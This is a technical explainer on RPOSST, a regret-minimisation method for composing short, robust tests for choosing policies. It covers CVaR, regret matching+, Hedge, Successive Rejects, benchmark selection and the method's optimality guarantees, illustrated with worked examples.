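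The uncertainty distribution matters as much as the CVaR level. Suppose 99 tuning policies are aggressive drivers, one is polite, and all are equally likely. With the plain average as the only target and CVaR at 10%, the adversary can give the polite driver at most a tenth of the weight, even if the test's estimate for that driver is completely wrong. At 1%, it could give the polite driver all of the weight. Copying policies has the same effect as changing their probabilities, so a training run that saves many nearly identical versions can reduce the weight available to a run that saved only one.

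A developer who considers a rare type of policy especially important can assign it a higher probability than its expected frequency. The distribution then reflects both how likely each type of policy is and how much the developer wants to avoid misjudging it. Under CVaR at 1%, a policy with a probability of 0.1% can receive at most 10% of the weight, and raising its probability to 1% removes that limit. A type of policy with a probability of zero gets no weight at any setting, including the worst case.

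## How regret-minimising updates find good weights

Choosing k and N, or a CVaR level, fixes what the tester should minimise but doesn't supply the weights. In the three-policy example, making two errors equal was enough to find them. With 148 pairs of policy and target weighting, nobody knows in advance which errors will matter. RPOSST finds the weights by playing the game repeatedly. It starts each possible group of test cases at equal weights, then in each round works out the adversary's response and adjusts the weights. Morrill and colleagues ran 500 rounds in their experiments.

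### Why low regret is enough

Regret compares the tester's total loss with the total loss of the best single choice of weights against the same moves by the adversary. Let v(t) be the tester's weights in round t, and let ℓ_t(v) be the loss that weights v would suffer from the adversary's choice in that round. Then

Regret(T) = Σ_t ℓ_t(v(t)) − min over v of Σ_t ℓ_t(v)

Suppose the tester uses c2 and c3 with equal weights for two rounds, and the adversary picks policy A and then policy B. The tester loses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The best fixed choice in hindsight, a weight of 0.75 on c2, would have lost 0 + 0.225, so the regret is 0.025.

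A tester can have no regret and still lose heavily in every round, so low regret alone doesn't mean that a test is good. Low regret becomes useful when the adversary always makes the most damaging choice. Let F(v) be the loss from that choice when the weights are v, V the lowest value that F can take, and v* the weights that achieve it.

1. In every round the tester loses F(v(t)), because the adversary picks a best response.
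2. By the definition of regret, these losses add up to at most Σ_t ℓ_t(v*) + Regret(T).
3. None of the terms ℓ_t(v*) exceeds V, because V is the most that any adversary can inflict on v*.

Dividing by the number of rounds gives

mean of F(v(t)) ≤ V + Regret(T)/T

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the tester's typical round is close to optimal. Freund and Schapire used a version of this argument to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

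### Regret matching+

RPOSST keeps regret low with a rule called regret matching+. It is a variant of regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, added the step that resets negative totals to zero. For each test case i in the group, the program stores a total Q_i, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

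1. Set each weight to v_i = Q_i / Σ Q_i, or use equal weights if every total is zero.
2. Find the adversary's best response and calculate a payoff u_i for each test case.
3. Calculate the regret for not having put all the weight on test case i, which is ρ_i = u_i − Σ v_i u_i.
4. Replace each Q_i by Q_i + ρ_i, or by zero if that sum is negative.

The payoffs have to come from a loss that is linear in the weights, and the test error isn't linear, because it is an absolute value. Convexity gets around this. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so for any other weights v′

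ℓ(v) − ℓ(v′) ≤ ∇ℓ(v) · (v − v′)

where ∇ℓ(v) lists the slopes of the loss at v. The regret calculated from the tangents is therefore at least as large as the true regret, and a rule that keeps the first low also keeps the second low. The payoffs are the slopes with their signs reversed.

For the absolute error, the payoffs can be read off the result matrix. The payoff of test case i is policy j's result on it, u_i = R_ij, if the short test scores the policy too low, and −R_ij if it scores the policy too high. Weight thus moves towards the test cases on which an underrated policy did well. With squared error, the payoff is R_ij multiplied by twice the gap between the target and the score, so smaller errors lead to smaller adjustments. When the adversary keeps several pairs, the program averages their payoffs.

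The reason why the rule works is a piece of geometry. The weights are proportional to the totals, and the weighted average of the regrets ρ_i is zero by construction, so Σ Q_i ρ_i = 0 in every round. The new regrets are at right angles to the existing totals. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of the squared totals grows by at most Σ ρ_i² per round, and resetting negative totals can only make it smaller. If the payoffs within a round never differ by more than L, then after T rounds no total can exceed L√(mT), where m is the number of test cases in the group. The totals are never smaller than the true accumulated regrets, so

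Regret(T) ≤ L√(mT)

and the regret per round is at most L√(m/T). To cut this bound by a factor of ten, the developer needs a hundred times as many rounds.

Morrill and colleagues take the bound from *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015), which also bounds the rule's tracking regret. Tracking regret compares the player with a sequence of choices that may change over time.

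### The rule at work on three policies

For the short test made of c2 and c3, the best possible largest error is 0.12, with a weight of 0.6 on c2. Starting from equal weights, with an adversary that always picks the worst policy, regret matching+ goes through these first four rounds:

| Round | Weight on c2 | Adversary picks | Largest error | Regrets of c2 and c3 | New totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
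| 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.20 | 0.40 and −0.40 | 0.40 and 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | B | 0.40 | 0 and 0.70 | 0.40 and 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.36 | A | 0.31 | 0.51 and −0.29 | 0.91 and 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.69 | B | 0.18 | −0.22 and 0.48 | 0.69 and 0.89 |

In the first round, the short test gives A a score of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The payoffs are A's results, 0.8 on c2 and 0 on c3. Their weighted average is 0.4, so the regrets are 0.4 and −0.4. The negative regret becomes zero, which leaves all the weight on c2. This is a large overreaction, because B scored only 0.1 on c2 and the second round's test therefore underrates B by 0.40, twice the first round's error.

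The swings shrink as the totals grow, because each round's regrets then change the proportions less. Even so, the rule isn't designed to improve the weights in every round.

On the same example, the older rule, without the reset, also puts all the weight on c2 in the second round, but c3 carries over its negative total and gains less from B. In the third round, c2 has a weight of 0.57 and the largest error is only 0.14. In the fourth round, the rule puts all the weight on c2 again and the largest error returns to 0.40. Tammelin preferred the reset because, in one-card poker, the new algorithm's average strategy needed less than a tenth as many iterations to reach the same accuracy. Some of that improvement may have come from the averaging, which gave later iterations more weight.

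### Which round to keep

After the last round, the developer must turn the sequence of weights into one test. The inequality above bounds the mean of the largest errors, so the developer has three good options.

The developer can average the weights over all rounds. F is convex, so its value at the average weights is at most the mean of its values over the rounds. Another option is to keep the weights from the round with the lowest value of F, since the lowest value can't exceed the mean. The developer can also pick a round at random. F is never below its optimum V, so its value can exceed V by more than Regret(T)/(pT) in at most a fraction p of the rounds. With p = 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that F in a randomly chosen round exceeds V by no more than ten times the average regret.

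The argument gives no guarantee for the last round. In the example, the last round is a poor choice at each of these stopping points:

| Rounds played | Largest error, last round | Largest error, best round so far | Largest error, average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.147 |
| 8 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.122 |
| 16 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.123 |
| 24 | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

The average can get worse as the game goes on, as it does here between rounds 16 and 24, but the best round so far can't. The average still does well early on because the adversary alternates between A and B and the tester's opposite mistakes partly cancel out.

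Keeping the best round requires knowing each round's true loss. Morrill and colleagues calculate it exactly, which is possible under CVaR with a finite list of pairs. They rely on a lemma from *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019). Lockhart and colleagues wanted to train game-playing policies directly against worst-case opponents without also storing an average policy, which is awkward to do with a neural network.

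With the general k-of-N measure, each round's loss depends on which N pairs the program draws, so the round with the lowest observed loss may only have had a lucky draw. Morrill and colleagues therefore stop at a round chosen at random in advance, using a theorem by Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. For a fixed group of test cases, averaging the weights would also work and need only one extra short list of numbers per group.

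Johanson and colleagues admit that they stop when it is convenient or when the computing time runs out, which they expect to be random enough. Chen and Bowling did the same. This is probably harmless in a poker program that runs for weeks, but the small example gives some reason for caution. From round 4 to round 24, every even-numbered round has a largest error of at least 0.17. A developer who stopped after round 20 because 20 is a convenient number would get an error of 0.194, compared with 0.139 after round 19.

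The bound is very loose here. The payoffs in the example never differ by more than 0.8 within a round, so after 24 rounds the average or best weights are guaranteed an excess of at most 0.8√(2/24), or about 0.23. The best round's actual excess is 0.002. To guarantee an excess below 0.01 in advance, the developer would have to plan for 12,800 rounds. When the program can calculate the loss exactly, it makes more sense to track the best value and stop when it no longer improves.

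### Hedge

The best-known alternative to regret matching+ is Hedge, from Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They introduce it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to divide his money among friends who bet better. After each race, he shifts money towards the friends who lost less. Hedge does this by multiplication. With losses ℓ_i between 0 and 1 and a fixed number β between 0 and 1, the update is

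w_i ← w_i × β^(ℓ_i)

followed by rescaling so that the weights add up to one. With a suitable β, the regret after T rounds is at most √(2T ln m) + ln m.

The logarithm in Hedge's regret bound makes a big difference when there are many options. For 46 test cases and 500 rounds, the bound is about 66, compared with 152 for regret matching+. For a group of two, the bounds are 27 and 32, so the logarithm is little reason to switch RPOSST to Hedge when the test is this small.

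Morrill, Walsh and colleagues acknowledge the better bound in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection (Supplementary Material)*, but say that Hedge tends to do worse in practice. They cite papers about solving poker games, and it isn't clear that the finding carries over to choosing two or three weights. In the three-policy example, Hedge does better. Freund and Schapire's formula gives a β of about 0.81 for 24 rounds. With that β, Hedge's largest errors in the first four rounds are 0.20, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.14, and it reaches 0.121 by the ninth.

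However, this depends on having chosen β for the right scale. If the developer records the same results out of 100 and leaves β unchanged, Hedge puts practically all the weight on c2 in the second round. Regret matching+ has no setting to tune, and it produces the same weights on either scale because multiplying every payoff by 100 also multiplies every total by 100. This is convenient when one result matrix contains win rates and another contains poker chips. It matters even more in large sequential games, where solvers run a separate copy of the rule at each decision point and the stakes vary between points.

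### Why not use linear programming?

For a fixed group of test cases, a finite list of pairs and the absolute error, the developer doesn't need a learning rule at all. The problem is a small linear program. Let s be a policy's target score under one of the target weightings. The program minimises z subject to

Σ_i v_i R_ij − s ≤ z and s − Σ_i v_i R_ij ≤ z, for every pair

with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. For c2 and c3 there are six of these inequalities, and a solver returns the weights 0.6 and 0.4 and the error 0.12 directly. With 148 pairs there are 296 inequalities but still only three unknowns, the two weights and z.

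CVaR at level η needs a few more variables. The program chooses a threshold a and an excess e_j for each pair, where e_j is at least zero and at least the pair's error minus a. It then minimises

a + (1/η) Σ_j p_j e_j

where p_j is the probability of the pair. This is again linear, and modern solvers handle problems of this size in a fraction of a second. All the experiments by Morrill and colleagues were of this kind, with at most three test cases in a group, so linear programming could have found the exact weights every time.

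The case for regret matching+ therefore depends on settings beyond those experiments. In some, the developer can sample from the uncertainty distribution but can't list its outcomes, for example because the target weightings come from a continuous distribution. A linear program would then have to work from one fixed sample, while the learning rule can use fresh draws in each round. Regret matching+ also adapts more easily to a different measure of error. Squared error would require a different kind of solver, but regret matching+ would need only a new formula for the slopes. Learning rules are usually justified by the size of the game, but size matters less in RPOSST because each group is small. The main difficulty is the number of groups, which is the same for either method.

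Regret matching+ takes only a few lines of code, and a program can update the weights of all 1,035 pairs of test cases at once. These practical advantages may matter little to a developer who already has a good solver and a finite matrix.

### An adversary with too many options to store

A sampling adversary can't be an ordinary regret-minimising learner like the tester, because no computer could store weights for all its decisions. In a k-of-N game, a complete strategy for the adversary would specify which pairs to keep from each collection that the program might draw. With 148 pairs and N = 100, there are about 10^71 such collections. If the distribution is continuous, there are infinitely many.

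Johanson and colleagues had solved this problem in poker with an algorithm called CFR-BR. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10^18 game states, so programmers usually simplify it by treating similar situations as identical, then let two regret-minimising players practise in the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues had found that as a strategy gets closer to perfect in the simplified game, it can become easier to beat in the real one. They wanted to simplify the game for only one player and let the opponent use every detail, but the opponent's strategy was then too large to store.

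CFR-BR replaces that opponent with one that calculates a best response to the current strategy in every round and keeps no memory of earlier rounds. This opponent can't have positive regret, because in each round it does at least as well as any fixed strategy would have done. The guarantees for the learning player still hold, and the bound doesn't depend on how many options the opponent has.

In full-size poker, computing one best response took 76 days of processor time, even with an accelerated method. Johanson and colleagues therefore used a hybrid opponent, which learns in the early part of the game and calculates best responses only in one randomly chosen continuation per round. This made the computation feasible, but the guarantee then covered only the average strategy. They used the algorithm to find the least exploitable strategy reported for the game by then.

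The adversary's job is much easier in a k-of-N game because it only has to sort the pairs drawn in that round. Chen and Bowling saw that this made CFR-BR a good fit for their game, and it fits RPOSST for the same reason. RPOSST also keeps the restriction to one side, since the tester may use only m test cases while the adversary can exploit anything in the matrix.

### Putting the learner on the adversary's side

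The roles can also be reversed. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a system that has learned to imitate an expert and must recognise when conditions have changed too much for it to continue. For example, a car trained on dry, sunny roads should pull over in a blizzard. The system follows one base policy and checks it against a small set of validators, which are other policies that agree with the expert in every training demonstration. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently from the base policy.

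The set of validators serves a similar purpose to a short test, since a few policies have to stand in for a very large number. Goel and colleagues set up a game in which a challenger picks a competing policy and the other side picks K validators. The challenger's payoff is the share of recorded journeys on which its policy departs from the base policy before any validator does. Here the challenger is the no-regret learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all the competing policies and shifts it towards those that the current validators miss.

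The validating side responds by drawing K policies at random from the challenger's distribution. This works because the challenger's policy and the validators are then independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the first to depart from the base policy. If K is 10, the challenger's policy departs before all the validators with a probability of at most 1/11, whatever the distribution is and however many policies there are.

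These random draws protect against the challenger's current mix but not necessarily against each policy. Protection against every policy comes from minimising regret, because the learner would have found any policy that the validators kept missing. The validator sets from all the rounds together therefore cover every competitor almost equally well. Goel and colleagues draw several of these sets and merge them. They can't keep only the last set, for the same reason that a best reply to the adversary's final mix in RPOSST can be a poor test.

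To reach a failure rate of order ρ, Hedge needs a number of rounds proportional to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ρ², where M is the number of policies and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a million policies, ln M is only about 14. The square-root bound for regret matching+ would require a number of rounds proportional to M. But Hedge still has to update every policy's weight in each round, so for large classes Goel and colleagues replace it with a method that randomly perturbs the data and searches for the best policy on the perturbed data.

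### Faster variants

Much of the recent work on regret matching+ tries to improve on the 1/√T rate, mainly through prediction. Before choosing the next weights, the rule adds an estimate of the next regrets, usually by assuming that the last payoffs will occur again. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, point out that the predictive version is the strongest on most benchmark games but can still be as slow as 1/√T, even in a game with three actions per player. They trace this to rounds in which the totals shrink, which makes the strategy unstable and harder for the opponent to predict. In their variant, the overall size of the totals never falls. When both players use it, the error of the average strategies falls in proportion to 1/T, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many rounds instead of a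 hundred.

Later papers have simplified the method and extended the guarantees. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) proves the 1/T rate for a version that uses the last payoffs as its prediction. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) get the same rate by adding only half of the predicted regret and letting the players update in turn, and the players' last-round strategies also converge to an equilibrium. According to *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026), regret matching+ and its predictive version lack this last-round guarantee, and can fail to converge even when each player has only three actions.

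These results assume that both players learn gradually, so that each can roughly predict the other. But the adversary in RPOSST switches immediately to the worst policy. In the first 24 rounds of the three-policy example, it alternates between A and B every round, so a tester who expected the last payoffs to recur would always be wrong. In the first four rounds of this example, the predictive version's largest errors are 0.20, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.28. Plain regret matching+ does better in the third and fourth rounds, with largest errors of 0.31 and 0.18.

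To get the faster rate, a developer could replace the best-responding adversary with a second learner that keeps a weight for each pair, and then use the tester's average weights. The list of pairs must be short enough to store. If it is, and the error is absolute error, a linear program would give the exact answer.

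## Choosing which test cases to keep, and whether to keep them fixed

Regret matching+ finds good weights for each possible set of test cases, but the developer still has to choose a set. The 46 opponents in the Gran Turismo pool form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with the size of the test.

### How far a full search can go

Morrill and colleagues needed about 90 seconds on a laptop processor to run 500 rounds of RPOSST on the Gran Turismo results. If that covered all 1,035 pairs, each pair took about 0.09 seconds. The table uses the same time for each larger set, although larger sets would take slightly longer.

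| Test size | Sets in a full search | Estimated time | Sets when adding one test case at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,035 | 90 seconds | 91 |
| 3 | 15,180 | 23 minutes | 135 |
| 4 | 163,185 | 4 hours | 178 |
| 5 | 1,370,754 | 34 hours | 220 |
| 6 | 9,366,819 | 10 days | 261 |
| 10 | 4.1 billion | 12 years | 415 |

On one laptop, a full search becomes impractical at around five or six test cases. Many computers can share the work because each set can be checked independently, but this raises the limit only slightly. A hundred laptops would need about 13 hours to check every set of seven. A larger pool also lengthens the search. With 1,000 test cases to choose from, checking every pair would take half a day and checking every triple nearly six months.

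### Choosing between sets with noisy losses

If the program can calculate every loss exactly, as in all the RPOSST experiments, it keeps the set and weights with the lowest loss from any round. The general k-of-N measure gives only noisy estimates of the losses, so among a thousand sets, the one with the lowest observed loss probably has a higher true loss. The developer could average many draws for every set, but most of the draws would go to clearly bad sets.

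For this case, RPOSST uses an algorithm called Successive Rejects, from Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It spends a fixed number of draws on finding the best of several options whose results are noisy. With K options and n draws, there are K − 1 phases. In phase k, the program draws losses for every remaining option until each has a total of

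n_k = (n − K) / (L(K) × (K + 1 − k)), rounded up, where L(K) = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

It then drops the option with the worst average. The last one left is the answer.

Suppose the losses for the three pairs of test cases in the three-policy example are noisy, with true averages of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.26. With 300 draws, each pair gets 75 in the first phase. The program will probably then drop the pair at 0.26 and give the other two 37 more draws each. The close decision between 0.12 and 0.15 therefore uses 112 draws per pair, compared with 100 if the program had divided the draws equally. The advantage is much larger with a thousand sets, since the program drops most of them early.

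Audibert and colleagues proved that, for results between 0 and 1, the probability of picking the wrong option is at most

K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(n − K) / (L(K) × H))

H is the largest result of dividing i by the squared gap between the best option and the i-th best, for i from 2 to K. In the example, H is 2/0.03², or about 2,222, and the bound guarantees a 95% chance of success only after about 12,100 draws. Far fewer would probably be enough, because the bound allows for losses anywhere between 0 and 1 and the errors here vary much less. Each draw also takes little compute, since the program only looks up stored results. If the algorithm picks the wrong set because two are nearly equal, the mistake does little harm.

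L(K) grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) proved in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that no algorithm can avoid this factor on every problem, although researchers had generally believed that a better algorithm could.

The division of draws between phases can be improved. In *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, Khair and Komiyama (2026) found that, with normally distributed noise and many options, the guaranteed rate at which the original schedule reduces errors is only about a quarter of the best possible. The original schedule puts too many draws in the early phases. While many options remain, the program is unlikely to drop the best one even with few draws, because its results would have to be worse than those of all the others at once. Khair and Komiyama therefore moved draws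 to the later phases, so that with many options the last two get about four times as many as before. The new schedule guarantees at least 11/12 of the best possible rate.

The new schedule made clearly fewer mistakes than the original in nine of 12 simulated problems and clearly more in one. In the problem where it did worse, which had 40 options and 8,000 draws, it picked the wrong option 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the original. It had drawn each option only 27 times before the first elimination, compared with 53 times for the original. A developer with a small sampling budget may therefore be better off with the original schedule.

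The result matrix is noisy, whether the test cases are chosen by Successive Rejects or by an exact calculation. Morrill and colleagues ran each Gran Turismo pairing 20 times, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the calculated losses of two sets differ by 0.01, repeating the races could easily reverse their order.

### Adding test cases a few at a time

For larger tests, Morrill and colleagues suggest running RPOSST in a loop. The developer chooses one or two test cases, marks them as compulsory, and runs the program again to find the next ones. Each run retunes the weights of all the chosen test cases, so those chosen early stay in the test but their weights can change. Building a six-case test two at a time means checking 1,035 + 946 + 861 = 2,842 sets instead of 9.4 million.

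This kind of greedy selection can miss the best set, because test cases that work well together may do poorly alone. In the three-policy example, the largest error is 0.40 with c1 alone, 0.40 with c2 alone and 0.60 with c3 alone, yet the best pair is c2 and c3. The loop starts with c1 or c2, which also tie on mean error. It then adds c3 in either case, and the error ends at 0.12, the best possible, if it started with c2, but at 0.15 if it started with c1.

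Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value when the objective is submodular and adding an item never does harm. Submodular means that adding an item never helps more after other items have joined the set than it did before. The reduction in largest error isn't submodular, because adding c2 to c1 reduces the error by 0.14, from 0.40 to 0.26, but adding it to c1 and c3 reduces it by 0.15, from 0.15 to zero. Developers could compare the loop with a full search on a small test, where both are feasible, to see how much accuracy the loop loses.

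### Choosing test cases for average coverage

Smola chose an objective that does have the greedy guarantee. Called facility location, it measures how well the selected benchmarks represent all the others. Each benchmark j in the pool gets a credit equal to its correlation with the most similar selected benchmark, and the program maximises the total:

F(A) = Σ_j max over i in A of r_ij

where A is the selected set and r_ij is the correlation between benchmarks i and j across models, with negative values counted as zero. Yao and colleagues had already used this objective for benchmarks. Smola compared it with explained variance, which predicts each benchmark from all the selected ones jointly, and with two measures of information, entropy and mutual information.

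The comparison used 11 score matrices built from public results. One covered 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and another covered 118 language models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards, with only 31% of the scores present. For each matrix, Smola repeated the selection and prediction over 50 splits of the models into training and held-out groups. The table gives the share of variation explained by predictions from five selected benchmarks. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the training average.

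| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 exam subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| 114 pooled benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| 49 benchmarks, 83 models | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola compared the methods in 32 combinations of matrix and test size. Facility location was significantly better than random choice in 16 of them and never significantly worse. It was never significantly worse than mutual information or entropy, and beat each in 15 combinations. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, by at most 0.005.

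Entropy does worse because it favours benchmarks that the selected ones predict poorly. Such a benchmark may be unlike any other in the pool, and so be of little use for predicting the rest. Mutual information tends to choose benchmarks that the others predict well, but these aren't necessarily good predictors themselves. Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the advice. Mutual information had appeared to beat entropy only because rounding errors decided an exact tie in entropy's first choice.

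Greedy selection came much closer to the best result than its guarantee requires. For sets of three, Smola checked every combination on the four matrices in the table, and the greedy choice averaged at least 98.8% of the best facility-location value on each. Careful selection mattered less for larger tests. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 with one benchmark but by only 0.023 with five, where the difference was no longer significant.

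Facility location rewards average coverage, so it can omit a test case that RPOSST would keep. Suppose a few policies do exceptionally badly on a test case that resembles no other. Selecting it adds little to the facility-location objective, since it represents only itself. RPOSST might select it if leaving it out would make the short test badly overrate those policies.

RPOSST needs a full matrix of scores, whereas Smola's method can work with missing scores. But Smola's method relies on correlations, which are hard to estimate from few models. When Smola used about a tenth of the models for training on the pooled benchmarks, the figure for facility location fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as for random choice. A developer with a dozen tuning policies would have good reason to distrust correlations, although RPOSST is also limited to the information in those policies.

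Smola's method can also account for the number of questions in each benchmark, by choosing the benchmark with the largest gain per question. On the exam subjects, with a limit of 1% of all questions, this explained 0.836 of the variation, compared with 0.373 when the method ignored the number of questions. RPOSST limits only the number of test cases, so a ten-minute race and an afternoon with a human tester count the same. If test cases take very different amounts of time, the developer could compare all sets that fit a time limit instead of all sets of the same size.

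### One fixed test or a new draw each time

In the main version of RPOSST, which Morrill and colleagues call sequential, the adversary sees the chosen test cases and the test stays fixed. In their simultaneous version, the adversary must choose without seeing the test cases, so it can't exploit the weaknesses of one particular set and needs policies that cause large errors across all the sets the tester might use. The tester applies a regret-minimising rule to the choice of set as well as to the weights within each set. The algorithm then averages over all rounds, counting later rounds more, to give each set a probability. Each new evaluation uses a set drawn afresh from these probabilities.

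In the three-policy example, drawing the test cases at random lowers the guaranteed expected error from 0.12 to about 0.106 but makes the ranking much worse. The tester uses c2 and c3 with probability 7/17, and c1 and c3 otherwise. Policy A should score 0.60 and policy B 0.50.

| Test drawn | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| c2 and c3, weights 3/7 and 4/7 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| c1 and c3, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

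A ranks above B only if A gets the second test and B gets the first, which happens 24% of the time. The fixed test always ranks them correctly, despite its larger guaranteed error.

A compromise would be to wait until all the candidates are ready, then draw one set of test cases and use it for the whole group. Scores would then be comparable within a group but not between groups. This still wouldn't correct the ranking in the example, because B beats A on both tests.

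### When developers know the test

A fixed test has another weakness: if the people who train the policies know what is in it, they may train against the two chosen opponents and neglect the other 44. In an extreme case, a policy that always beats those two and loses to everyone else would score 100% on the short test but only about 4% on an equally weighted full test. The sequential adversary offers little protection against this because it can respond to the test cases only by choosing among the tuning policies, not by training a new policy to exploit the test.

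Random drawing reduces the gain from this kind of tuning. In the three-policy example, the fixed test gives c1 no weight, so a policy with a perfect result on c2 and c3 and zero on c1 would score 1 instead of its true 0.67, an excess of 0.33. With random drawing, all three test cases count on average. A developer would then gain most by neglecting c2, for an expected score of 0.82, an excess of only 0.16. How much random drawing helps depends on how widely the probabilities are spread. If nearly every draw includes the same opponent, developers will still train against it.

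Smola warns that cutting down a set of benchmarks could lead developers to overfit the ones that remain. The paper also tests a related problem, in which a benchmark's questions leak into the training data before anyone selects the benchmarks. Smola simulated leaks by raising one benchmark's scores for 10% or 30% of the models, then ran the selection again. In the strongest setting, which raised the scores of 30% of the models by a fifth of the score range, facility location and explained variance never put the inflated benchmark among their first five choices on any of three matrices. Entropy put it among its first five in 90% of trials on the text-embedding tasks, because the inflated scores had become harder to predict.

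This is encouraging for leaks that have already affected the score matrix. But the simulation raised scores by a fixed amount and did not model how developers respond to a published test, so it can't show how quickly a short test would lose its value. As precautions, Smola suggests making certain benchmarks compulsory and repeating the full evaluation from time to time. RPOSST can accommodate both, since it accepts compulsory test cases and a new full evaluation would supply new columns for the result matrix. Policies tuned to the old test could then serve as tuning policies for the next one.

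## What the procedure guarantees

Morrill and colleagues prove two guarantees for the version of RPOSST that keeps its test cases fixed, one for the exact calculation under CVaR and one for the general k-of-N measure with randomly drawn pairs. They prove no guarantee for the version that draws new test cases for every evaluation.

Both guarantees compare the finished short test with the best possible test of the same size. Let F(S, v) be the loss of a short test with test cases S and weights v, under the developer's chosen robustness measure. Let V* be the lowest loss that any set of m test cases can reach with any weights. The optimality gap is F(S, v) − V*.

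### The guarantee under CVaR

Suppose the developer can list every pair in the uncertainty distribution, runs T rounds for each possible set, and keeps the set and weights with the lowest loss from any round. The optimality gap is then at most a constant times √(m/T). Nothing in the calculation is random, so this holds every time. With the constant that Morrill and colleagues derive in their supplement, the result is

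F(S, v) − V* ≤ 2G√(m/T)

G is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the weight on one test case. For absolute error, G is 1 when all results lie between 0 and 1.

Regret matching+ has a regret of at most 2G√(mT) on each set, so the loss in the best round is within 2G√(m/T) of the lowest possible loss for that set. One of the sets can reach V*, so the lowest loss over all sets and rounds is within 2G√(m/T) of V*.

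The published statement gives only the rate and omits the factor 2G. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook on regret minimisation, advises against omitting constants because they carry the units, and recommends checking the units of every formula. Here √(m/T) is a pure number, but the gap is a win rate or a number of chips, and G supplies the unit.

With m = 2 and 500 rounds, as in many of the experiments, the bound is 2√(2/500), or about 0.13, which is slightly more than the test error of the best short test in the three-policy example. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds, or about four hours at the speed of the Gran Turismo runs.

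For absolute error, the developer can halve the bound. Morrill and colleagues allow slopes anywhere between −G and G, so the slopes for two test cases could differ by 2G. But with absolute error, the slopes in any one round are the results of the same policies, with the same signs, on different test cases. If all results lie between 0 and 1, these slopes can differ by at most 1. The bound is then 0.063 after 500 rounds, and 20,000 rounds are enough to bring it down to 0.01.

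The dependence on √T is harder to improve. According to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025), regret matching+ can't be guaranteed to converge faster than this across all zero-sum games, although it typically does much better in practice. A developer may well see faster progress on a particular result matrix but can't count on it in advance.

### Checking the gap after the run

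After the run, the developer can often show that the gap is much smaller than the bound. In the first 24 rounds on c2 and c3 in the three-policy example, the adversary picked policy A 12 times and policy B 12 times. Against those picks, the lowest average error any fixed weights could have had is 0.1125, with a weight of 0.75 on c2. The largest error is always at least the average of the errors on A and B, so no weights for this pair of test cases can have a largest error below 0.1125 either. The best round had a largest error of 0.122, so its gap from the optimum is less than 0.01, much smaller than the bound.

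To check a full search this way, the developer would calculate a lower limit like 0.1125 for every set and compare the finished test with the smallest limit. When a linear program can find the exact weights, this check is unnecessary because the gap is zero.

### The guarantee with sampled pairs

When the program has to draw its pairs, it keeps each set's weights from a round chosen at random between 1 and a maximum, T₁. Successive Rejects then chooses among the sets with a budget of T₂ further draws. Morrill and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − α),

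F(S, v) − V* ≤ ε/q, where ε = 2G√(m/T₁) + 2L√(2 ln(1/p)/T₁)

L is the largest possible loss, and α is the probability that Successive Rejects picks the wrong set. The values p and q describe a trade-off between the size of the gap and the confidence in it. The program doesn't use them, and the developer can work out the guarantee for any p and q between 0 and 1.

The proof has four steps:

1. **Regret on the sampled losses.** Whatever pairs the program draws, the regret on the sampled losses is at most 2G√(mT₁).
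2. **From sampled to expected losses.** The draws may have been kind to the tester, so the regret on the expected losses could be higher. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how much higher.
3. **A random round.** Together, these two steps limit the average excess loss over all rounds to ε. A randomly chosen round therefore stays within ε/q with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. **The choice of a set.** Successive Rejects finds the set with the lowest expected loss at the chosen round with a probability of at least 1 − α.

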